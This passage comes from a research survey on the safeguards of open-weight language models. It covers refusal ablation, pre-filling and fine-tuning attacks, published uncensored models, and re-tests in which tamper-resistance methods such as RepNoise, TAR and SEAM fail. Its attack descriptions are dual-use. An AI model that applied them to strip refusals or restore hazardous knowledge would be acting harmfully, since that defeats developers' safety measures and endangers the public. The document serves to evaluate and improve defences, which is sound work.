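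The location of that direction is also consistent with this. Arditi and colleagues measured it in the text between the user's request and the reply, and Joad and colleagues measured it at or near the end of that text. Both groups chose to look there, which weakens this evidence. Zhao and colleagues also looked earlier, and found the harmfulness signal within the request and the refusal signal after it.

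The first-words explanation could account for how ordinary fine-tuning accidentally weakens refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning examples nearly always open with a helpful answer, so they may teach the model to open that way whatever the request. The explanation fits refusal ablation less well, because ablation suppresses a signal throughout the reply, not just at the start.

The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem were only the first few words, developers could make pre-filling less effective by training models to stop partway through a harmful answer. But such a model would still contain the dangerous knowledge, and anyone with the weights could remove the new behavior by further training. The wrapper explanation has stronger support, since researchers have measured abilities before and after removing refusals in many models. It is also more worrying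 for anyone releasing weights.

### Ability with and without refusals

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, tried to measure how much refusals conceal. They define the "safety gap" as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. Ideally they would have posed realistic dangerous questions and had experts check the answers, but no such test was available and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They used a substitute:

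effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × compliance rate on harmful requests

The WMDP questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. To make sure refusals didn't lower measured accuracy, the researchers took the model's answer to be whichever of the four letters it gave the highest probability as its first token, regardless of what it would have written. They measured compliance separately, using the StrongREJECT grader on open-ended harmful questions.

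In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which already complied considerably more often when it was released.

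An example shows why the gap widens with size. Suppose the smallest and largest models both comply with 5% of harmful requests before the change and 95% after it. As released, they score 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03 and 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04. Without safeguards, they score 0.52 and 0.81. Someone who tested only the released versions would see hardly any difference between a small model and one 400 times its size, although the large one has much more knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues also found this pattern in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

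The method of removal affected how useful the models remained. The researchers asked 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model rate the replies. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, though the loss was smaller in larger models. Models that had undergone refusal ablation did about as well as before. The multiple-choice scores did not reveal the loss from fine-tuning, so a tester who relied on those alone would have overestimated how useful the fine-tuned models were. Removing refusals probably does not have to cause this loss, since ablation removed them without it.

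The capability score is only a rough proxy. A model that guessed every WMDP answer but complied with every request would still score 0.25. The formula also assumes that a model is as good at answering harmful questions as it is at answering the harmless ones in WMDP, so the score is too high for a model that is worse at the harmful ones. Accuracy stayed about the same while compliance rose enormously, and that result depends least on the formula. None of these models had safeguards designed to survive tampering.

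### How common modified models are

Many people who want a model without refusals don't need to modify one, because somebody else already has. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Casper (2025) gave a figure of about 7,000 in a talk the previous November, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. The small difference probably comes more from search terms than from any decline.

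10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched more broadly and found 12,360 Hugging Face entries connected with removing safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 of them were original modified models. Most of the rest were compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original, which run more easily on home computers. A language model sorted the entries, so the exact totals are uncertain, but the rate of publication clearly rose. People published about 89 new modified models a month until late 2025, when software appeared that automated most of the work, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

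These counts don't measure how many people use the models or what they use them for. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended a modified model, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. It judged the others ambiguous, since a chatbot or a security tool without refusals can have legitimate uses. The evidence of harm is clearer for image generators. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

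Hugging Face forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or produce malicious code, but a model without refusals doesn't necessarily break that rule. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found similar models still on the site a month later, and the company did not explain the difference. Even consistent enforcement would do little, because the compressed copies are in other people's accounts and on other sites. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. Asked whether the site should host such models, Arditi said he felt "a bit torn".

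## Prompt attacks and weight changes tried on the same models

Removing a model's refusals shows what a weight change can do, but researchers have to try prompt attacks and weight changes on the same models to learn how well prompt tests predict the results of weight changes. The most direct test of this is a 2025 study by Che and colleagues, who tried both on 65 versions of one model, each trained to lose hazardous knowledge of biology, and on nine models chosen mainly for their refusal training.

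### How the comparison worked

The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved eight copies at even intervals during each method's training. They also included one model that the inventors of TAR, one of the eight methods, had released, for a total of 65 models.

Most of the methods change the activations that hazardous text produces and leave other activations mostly unchanged. Circuit breaking, which the paper lists as representation rerouting, makes those activations unrelated to the original ones. TAR (tamper attack resistance) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. ELM (erasure of language memory) trains the model to answer as if it had never learned the subject.

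The researchers tested each version with five prompt attacks. Two used gradients to search for an effective string of tokens, and a third searched using the probabilities the model assigns to text. In the fourth, a second language model wrote and revised the string. The researchers wrote the fifth attack by hand.

Each version also underwent six forms of tampering. Two disturbed the activations, one at the input and the other at a deeper layer. A third, pruning, deleted the weights that seemed to matter least. The other three were low-rank fine-tuning on unrelated text, low-rank fine-tuning on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers.

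Every attack had to be universal, meaning that it used the same string, disturbance or edit for every question. An attack tailored to a single question could make the model output the right letter whether or not it contained the relevant knowledge.

### Two points from prompts, forty from tampering

The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for the best copy from each method. Guessing would score about 0.25.

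| Method | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering | Written answers (MT-Bench) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
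| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The last column rewards a method for removing hazardous knowledge and penalises it for damaging everything else:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio − 0.25)

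MT-Bench, which grades written answers, makes up half of the general ability figure, and the multiple-choice tests MMLU and AGIEval make up a quarter each. Circuit breaking lowered WMDP-Bio by 0.44 and general ability by only 0.01, so its score is 0.43 ÷ 0.45, or 0.96, the best of the eight.

The circuit-breaking model scored 0.26 on hazardous biology before any attack. The best of the five prompt attacks raised the score to 0.28, and the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. Tampering therefore restored 40 of the 44 points that unlearning had removed, compared with two for prompting. Even those two points may not be recovered knowledge, since the best prompt attack also added five points to the original model, which had nothing to recover. A tester who used only prompt attacks could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

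Tampering restored more than 30 points in all six models that could still write well. Even a single training step on non-hazardous biology text raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues describe all their fine-tuning as taking 16 steps or fewer, though their appendix lists some runs of up to 50. Both numbers are small compared with the thousands of model runs in their gradient-guided prompt searches, which achieved much less.

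TAR is the exception. Its score rose from 0.28 to 0.29 under prompts and only to 0.36 under tampering. But its MT-Bench score had dropped from 0.78 to 0.12, and few people would want to use it. The researchers call its resistance to fine-tuning "unremarkable" because it often struggled to write fluently. That may be a little harsh, since the gradient difference model wrote just as badly and tampering still raised its score to 0.67. Poor fluency therefore can't be the whole explanation for TAR's resistance.

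*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. After retraining, two models that had kept their general abilities regained 27 and 30 points of accuracy on the forgotten material, averaged over biology and cybersecurity questions. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, so a low score after tampering is a good sign only if the model still works.

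### Three components behind eleven attacks

Che and colleagues also asked how much one attack reveals about the others. They made a table of 65 models and 11 attacks, showing how many points each attack had raised each model's score. They gave more weight to models with better unlearning scores, so that broken models would count for less.

Three combined scores accounted for 89% of the variation in attack success. They came from principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that capture as much of the variation in a table as possible, much as one score for languages and one for sciences might summarise a pupil's marks in 11 subjects. If the attacks were unrelated, describing a model's weaknesses would take about 11 numbers.

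The largest component separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from everything else. Results from the prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97). Results from the tampering attacks correlated less, both with one another and with those from the prompt attacks. A tester who has run two or three of these prompt attacks will therefore learn little from another similar one, and much more from fine-tuning the model.

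Che and colleagues suggest that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. This is plausible, but the 89% is only a statistical pattern. The 65 models are also less varied than 65 separately trained models would be, because eight copies from one training run tend to share weaknesses. The researchers say this is why they don't treat their correlations as formal hypothesis tests.

### Tampering as a cautious estimate of prompt risk

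Someone who can edit a model's weights can always do at least as much harm as someone limited to prompts. But testers see only the strongest attack they tried, so a well-designed prompt could do more harm in their tests than a poorly designed edit.

Prompt attacks rarely beat fine-tuning. For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of low-rank and full fine-tuning with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. When they added undisclosed prompt attacks from AISI, which only the AISI-affiliated researchers could see, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

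So tampering tests can help even the developer of a closed model. If fine-tuning recovers little from a model, a new prompt probably won't recover much more. This is a cautious estimate, but the five exceptions show that it doesn't always hold.

For these two models, the results of prompt attacks were a poor guide to the effects of weight tampering. The best prompt attacks brought the circuit-breaking model to 0.28 and the TAR model to 0.29, so a tester with only those results would consider them about equally safe. Tampering brought the circuit-breaking model to 0.66 and the TAR model to 0.36.

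Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested both inferences by trying new prompts on models that Che and colleagues had released. Placing irrelevant filler text in another language before each question raised the ELM model's score from 0.33 to 0.55. Che and colleagues' best prompt attack had reached only 0.38, while tampering had reached 0.71. The original prompt tests had therefore missed a simple and effective attack, but the new result was consistent with the estimate from tampering. The ELM model started at 0.24 in the earlier study rather than 0.33, so the two groups may have scored the answers differently or used different copies of the model.

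The circuit-breaking model's score stayed between 0.30 and 0.33 under every prompt that Jang and colleagues tried. They also concluded from their prompt tests that RMU's unlearning was robust. That conclusion is wrong for models whose weights are released, because tampering with the weights had already raised an RMU model's score to 0.57.

Predicting which models are most vulnerable to prompts is a separate problem from estimating the worst case. Fine-tuning on biology papers gave high estimates, but milder tampering, such as pruning or fine-tuning on unrelated text, tracked the success of prompt attacks more closely. Testers may not need tampering to rank models. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) attacked 33 small models with six prompt methods, using 727 prompts for each harmful request. Across model families, making the harmful requests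 without any attack ranked the models almost the same way as the full set of attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Disturbing the activations at the input predicted success rates better but ranked the models slightly less accurately.

### The nine refusal models

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine existing public versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth to comply with everything. This time they used StrongREJECT to measure compliance instead of testing knowledge.

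Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception already complied with everything, so fine-tuning had little left to unlock. Three components accounted for 96% of the variation, but this is less impressive than it sounds because nine models allow at most eight components. The researchers found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of the prompt attacks, but nine models are too few to establish whether one exists.

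One prompt attack, Cascade, challenged the cautious estimate because tampering did not generally beat it. Cascade is a proprietary method from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation, whereas the tampering tests allowed only one. Models that were weak against one attack still tended to be weak against the other. A developer who wants a cautious estimate for long conversations should therefore test the edited model in long conversations too. An attacker with the weights can combine tampering with Cascade.

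### Recovered knowledge or new knowledge

The most serious objection to these results is that an attack might teach the model something instead of revealing information it already contained. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors who had not appeared in its training. The questions evidently shared patterns that made correct answers more likely even without the facts.

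Optimised prompts can have the same problem. Feng and colleagues consider a prompt attack from earlier work that reached nearly 55% accuracy on about 1,300 four-option questions. Specifying one answer out of four takes two bits, so they estimate that specifying 55% of the answers takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The attack used a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000, which can hold about 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits. In principle, the string could have held the answers, but the calculation doesn't show that it did, and the attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten examples.

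An attacker who can alter a model's activations has even more freedom. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that one optimised artificial token can make models produce 150 random characters, which no model could have known. Such an attack can elicit "forgotten" text just as well from a model that never learned it.

These objections are weaker against the fine-tuning results. One training step on non-hazardous text can hardly teach a model hazardous biology, but it restored over 25 points in most cases. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning an RMU model on five harmless examples raised its WMDP-Bio score from 29.9% to 62.4%, nearly the original model's 64.4%. The most likely explanation is that most of the knowledge was still in the models. Some of the other fine-tuning runs used hazardous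 papers, so those could have taught the models a little.

The distinction also matters less for a developer deciding whether to release weights than for a theory of unlearning. If a model can provide hazardous information after a few minutes of training on harmless text, the safeguard has failed either way. The distinction matters more when the tester supplies hazardous material that a real attacker would struggle to find, because the test may then overstate the risk.

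### One base model and one kind of question

All 74 models in the study derive from a single 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024. The study also relied mainly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with known weaknesses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so a rise from 26% to 46% could come from favoring long answers rather than from knowing any biology. The rises to 64% or more are harder to explain this way, but part of them may have the same cause.

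Che and colleagues found a related limit when they gave the models a separate AISI test of hazardous biology. Scores on this test and on WMDP-Bio had a correlation of 0.64. After accounting for this correlation, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio did little to predict how a model would do on the AISI test. Their results seem to generalize better to new attacks than to new tasks.

Later studies have repeated parts of the comparison on other models. O'Brien and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, applied circuit breaking to a 6.9-billion-parameter model they had trained from scratch. The defense resisted prompt attacks fairly well but quickly stopped working under fine-tuning, even on text unrelated to biology. They tested the model on filtered versions of WMDP-Bio that left out many of the questions a model could guess, which makes shortcuts a less likely explanation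 for the results.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found a similar gap for refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. After they gave the model SEAM, a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, it complied with 2% of harmful requests in one collection. Pre-filling the reply, which leaves the weights unchanged, raised this to 6%, and refusal ablation raised it to 73%. The comparison was somewhat unfair because they tried one standard opening for the pre-filled reply but counted ablation as successful if any of 96 variants worked. With a single variant chosen in advance, ablation still reached 58%.

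Model size seems less of a limitation than it was in 2025. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B Instruct on harmful examples and got a StrongREJECT score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as easy to tamper with as its smaller relative. They ran no prompt attacks, so their results extend only the tampering half of the comparison to larger models.

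## Training methods meant to survive tampering, and what re-tests found

Ordinary refusal training offers little resistance to fine-tuning because developers designed it to work against people who only send prompts. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to design safeguards that also work against people who have the weights. The developer has to train such a safeguard into the model before release and can't fix released copies, while an attacker can retrain their copy as often as they like.

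*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for such a safeguard. It should require more training steps than an attacker has the resources to run, leave the model's ordinary abilities intact, work against harmful examples the developer has never seen, and still let honest users fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. The last condition makes the problem hard, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning are the same procedure applied to different text.

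### Turning harmful activations into noise

Rosati and colleagues start from the wrapper explanation of safety training. Their method, RepNoise, tries to destroy the internal information that a model would need to write a harmful answer. It trains the model to minimise

loss = (error on harmless text) + α × (distance of harmful activations from random noise) − β × (error on harmful text)

The first term preserves ordinary abilities. The second pushes the activations that harmful text produces at every layer towards random numbers. The third has a minus sign, so it rewards the model for predicting harmful text badly. The constants α and β weight the second and third terms.

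To test RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, and had a classifier score the model's replies for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Training on all 10,000 raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the strength of the attack. The RepNoise model reached only 0.12 or 0.13. Qi and colleagues, who later re-tested the method, describe this result as a refusal rate of over 90% on harmful questions. Extra refusal training gave no protection, and neither did RepNoise without its noise term, which reached at least 0.70.

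The defence works only if the noise reaches the network's early layers. When Rosati and colleagues kept the earliest third of the layers fixed while installing the defence, the attacked model scored 0.73, as if it had no defence. Keeping the last third fixed made almost no difference. The defended model lost about one point on MMLU and learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did.

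RepNoise also resisted attacks that used kinds of harm missing from the defensive training, as long as the examples came from the same collection. It could fail against a different collection of harmful questions, which is a serious weakness because a developer can't know which examples an attacker will use. Rosati and colleagues report this weakness and also that a more thorough attack can succeed. They write that RepNoise "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence".

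### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attacked their own model during training. Their method, TAR, begins with an unlearning step much like RepNoise. On its own, this step lowered Llama 3 8B's score on WMDP-Bio to 27%, close to guessing, but the score averaged 62% after fine-tuning attacks.

Most of the resistance comes from the second step. The procedure runs a short fine-tuning attack on the current weights, measures how much dangerous ability the attack has recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. It does this 750 times, with simulated attacks of up to 64 training steps. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

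λ₁ × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after an attack, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is large when the attacked model is dangerous, and L_retain is large when the unattacked model has lost ordinary ability. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two terms. Calculating exactly how each weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computing, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and ignore how the shift would change with the starting weights.

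The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the attacked model for being as unsure as possible about which token comes next, which kept the attacker's training error high throughout the simulated attacks. In models trained instead to make that error as large as possible, it exploded during the attacker's first few steps but was low afterwards, so an attacker who kept training would have succeeded.

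The original paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and reported tests against 28 "adversaries". On WMDP-Bio, the TAR model averaged 31% after these attacks, compared with 58% for RMU and about 70% for a model with no safeguard. Harmless fine-tuning on economics texts raised the TAR model's economics score by five points and its WMDP-Bio score by only two.

The protection lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology from 67% to 55%. Giving the simulated attacks a quarter of the weight kept that accuracy at 62.5%, but raised the average WMDP-Bio score after attacks by about five points. A developer can therefore trade some resistance for usefulness, at least within the range tested.

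### Five more runs of the same attack

Qi and colleagues re-tested RepNoise and TAR in late 2024, using the defended models that the methods' developers had published. Nearly all the attacks they ran were of the kind the two methods were designed to resist. They changed only details that an attacker would be free to change.

The first detail was the order of the training examples. Fine-tuning processes examples in small batches, so their order affects the final weights. The original RepNoise code always used the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three attack strengths, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

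The TAR results changed in the same way. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of these three attacks five times, the best run of each passed 60%. The published figures were within the range of the new ones, so the original results were genuine, but each came from a single run of an attack whose results vary widely.

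An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the most successful result, just as someone limited to prompts can keep retrying. The defense's worst result over several runs is therefore a better guide to security than a single run or an average.

Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the original research code with a widely used training program and kept the attack nearly the same. The attack now succeeded consistently against RepNoise, leaving the model about as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became more reliable. If a safeguard fails after a switch to more standard software, its earlier success probably depended partly on quirks in the original test code.

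A small change to the training configuration had a similar effect on TAR. One of the original attacks gave erratic results and sometimes failed, but after Qi and colleagues adjusted how the size of the training steps varied over the run, it recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. This seems to be because fine-tuning a TAR model is unstable at the start. The first gradients are enormous and cause jumps in the weights that damage the model. Much of the protection disappears when training starts smoothly. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss partly to avoid a defence that worked only in the first few steps, but apparently they only partly succeeded.

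TAR appears to resist very short attacks. In tests by Che and colleagues, where most attacks lasted 16 steps or fewer, tampering raised a TAR model's score only to 36%. The attacks here ran for up to 1,000 steps, which may explain the different results.

### What the benchmarks missed

The format of the questions also affected scores, even with no change to the weights. The standard WMDP test gives the model a bare question and checks which of the four answer letters it assigns the highest probability. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on this test. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in an ordinary chat format and took the answer from the full written reply, the score rose above 45%, whether a person or another language model extracted the answers. So the model had kept much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

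A second version of TAR fixed this problem but often answered harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. Qi and colleagues measured fluency with perplexity, which is higher when a separate language model assigns the text a lower probability. Across 100 harmless biology questions, perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR version and 16.4 for the second.

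Broader tests found more damage. All figures below are percentages. In the last two rows, higher numbers mean the model fulfilled more harmful requests.

| Test | Original Llama 3 8B | First TAR version | Second TAR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
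| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The model lost about ten points on MMLU and could hardly do school mathematics any more. A developer who looked only at MMLU might accept the loss. The model had also become more willing to help with harmful requests in general, probably because the new training had overwritten some of its earlier refusal training.

Qi and colleagues also doubt the inventors' claims that RepNoise and TAR remove information, because harmless training reversed much of the methods' effect. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning the TAR model on material it was meant to retain largely restored its accuracy on the hazardous questions.

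They also criticise how the TAR paper counted attacks. Of the 28 "adversaries", 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Low-rank fine-tuning largely defeated TAR even in the original tests, but it made up only two of the 28. Suppose 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two brought it to 70%. The average would be about 28%, which looks like near-total success for the defence, even though a real attacker would use one of the two that worked.

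### How Tamirisa and colleagues replied

In a revised version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the main finding and explained part of it. A bug in the software that shuffled their examples had caused the attacks in their tests to use example orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After they fixed the bug, attacks of 1,000 steps gave the same variable results that Qi and colleagues had found.

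They traced the chat-format problem to the training examples meant to preserve ordinary abilities, which included a significant amount of the hazardous material that TAR was supposed to suppress. Cleaning the data and retraining removed the vulnerability.

The revised paper makes a narrower claim. Its attacks last 500 steps by default, and at that length TAR held up consistently across different orders in nearly all the tests. It uses 26 biology attacks instead of 28, and the average WMDP-Bio score after them is 35%, slightly worse than the original 31% but still far below the 65% for RMU. Tamirisa and colleagues also point out that TAR was trained against attacks of only 64 steps, so its resistance generalised to much longer ones. Training against longer simulated attacks gave longer protection, which suggests that developers could get more resistance by using more computing power.

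They also repaired a known weakness. A two-stage attack had raised an earlier version's score on WMDP-Bio to 59%. After they added a simulated form of that attack to the training, the score fell to 30%, and the average over all attacks improved by about ten points. Low-rank fine-tuning still worked better than most other attacks. The repair is encouraging for a developer who knows which attacks to expect, but it also suggests that resistance depends heavily on which attacks the developer simulates.

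### Making harmful training ruin the model

The attacks on RepNoise and TAR succeeded because harmful training still made the model better at harmful tasks. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method meant to make such training damage everything else the model can do. SEAM builds on a 2023 proposal by Peter Henderson and colleagues for smaller models.

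SEAM works on gradients. Let g_a be the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of its error on harmless ones. The key part of the loss is the cosine similarity between them:

L_sd = (g_a · g_b) ÷ (‖g_a‖ × ‖g_b‖)

The cosine similarity of the gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. SEAM trains the model to make this similarity as low as possible.

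One step of harmful fine-tuning shows why this sets a trap. The attacker changes the weights from θ to θ − η × g_a, where η is a small step size and g_a is the gradient of the attacker's training error. If g_b is the gradient of the error on harmless examples, that error changes by approximately −η × (g_a · g_b). When g_a is (1, 0), g_b is (−1, 0) and η is 0.1, the error rises by about 0.1, so the model gets worse at harmless tasks, and training harder makes it worse still.

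The loss has two other terms. One makes the model start out worse at harmful examples, so that an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more. The other trains it to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps its ordinary abilities stable. Minimising L_sd directly would require second derivatives for billions of weights. Wang and colleagues avoid this by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

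Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on four general tests by less than one point. Under the strongest attack, that score fell from about 51% to under 30%, which is close to what guessing would score on some of the tests. Without L_sd, the scores hardly fell, so that term works roughly as intended. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the harmfulness score exceeds 10% while the general score stays above 30%, and they report that none of the attacks in their main comparison succeeded.

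Some of their other results come close to that line or cross it. They mixed harmful examples into mostly harmless training data, which an attacker might do to protect the model's abilities. With one harmful example in five, SEAM's harmfulness score was 9.5%, just under the limit, and its general score was intact. In another test, they attacked with kinds of harm that SEAM had not trained against. The weakest attack gave a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%, which counts as a successful attack by their own rule. SEAM still did much better than the undefended model, which scored 76.6% and 27.1% for harmfulness in these two tests. But an attack can sometimes leave the model somewhat harmful and still capable, rather than either harmless or ruined as the main results suggest.

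The calculation with η also holds only for small steps near the released weights. As training moves the weights, both gradients change, and the formula does not guarantee that they stay opposed. Wang and colleagues tried some attacks designed to get around the trap, but they leave to further research attacks meant to produce harmful abilities while preserving general ones. They have also not tested SEAM on very large models.

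### Scrambling or stressing harmful activations

Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training are often compared with these methods, although they were designed mainly to prevent jailbreaks. Both are meant to stop attacks the developer has not foreseen by changing how a model handles harmful activations.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. For harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, with negative values counted as zero, so it reaches its minimum when the two are at right angles. For ordinary text, the loss is the distance between the old and new activations, which keeps them close. If the model starts to write a harmful answer, the altered activations should interrupt it, whatever the prompt.

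Circuit breaking cut the average success rate of jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B from 38.1% to 3.8% over ten conditions, and hardly changed the score for written answers. The conditions included pre-filled replies and direct manipulation of the activations, but not fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues later fine-tuned a circuit-breaking model on harmful examples in five different ways. On average it fulfilled 85% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the same model with only its ordinary refusal training. RepNoise, on an older Llama model, reached 74.5%, and a version of TAR designed to protect refusals reached 64%. Six of circuit breaking's developers also worked on this re-test, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. Che and colleagues got a similar result for hazardous knowledge, most of which returned after fine-tuning.

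Latent adversarial training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests even when its internal activations are disturbed. In the version described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an optimiser takes the activations a harmful request produces partway through the network and adds a disturbance of limited size, chosen to make a harmful reply as likely as possible. The training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the disturbance. Ordinary adversarial training has to find strings of text that cause failures, which takes much longer. In one comparison, latent adversarial training needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

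Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training to reduce the success rate of pre-filled replies against Llama 3 8B from 49% to 7%, though refusal training without the disturbances had already reduced it to 13.5%. They could still jailbreak the model by hand. They also report that adding the disturbances to unlearning made it harder to reteach a model the forgotten material. In the tests by Che and colleagues, however, RMU with latent adversarial training had a higher WMDP-Bio score after tampering than RMU alone. Stephen Casper worked on both studies and was a senior member of the first team. Training a model against disturbances of limited size in a few layers apparently does not prepare it well enough for an attacker who can change every weight.

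### Attacks that involve no training

RepNoise, TAR and SEAM are all designed for an attacker who fine-tunes the model. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM and TAR against refusal ablation, which involves no fine-tuning. They trained their own SEAM and TAR versions of Llama 3.1 8B and sent them harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection. Refusal ablation raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM, but only from 5% to 26% for TAR. For the same model with neither safeguard, the rate rose from 13% to 85%.

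SEAM's failure makes sense because its trap harms the model when someone follows the harmful gradient, and ablation doesn't follow any gradient. In a separate test with one chosen form of ablation, the SEAM model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

TAR is harder to judge because its results vary widely. Its 26% under the full search over 96 variants, and just 6% under a single variant chosen in advance, suggest strong resistance. On another collection, HarmBench, Kuo and colleagues give its rate under the full search as 33% in one table and 77% in another. In a further experiment with BeaverTails and the same base model, the rate was 83%. The TAR model in the first experiment had also lost much of its ability, scoring 47% on MMLU, compared with 68% for the undefended model.

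Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, named after "abliteration", an informal term for refusal ablation. ART applies TAR's idea to a different attack. During training, it repeatedly ablates the model's refusals, then adjusts the weights so that the ablated model is worse at producing harmful text. In a 1-billion-parameter model, ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR.

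They also tried it on the 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows attack success rates on BeaverTails.

| Safeguard | After fine-tuning | After refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
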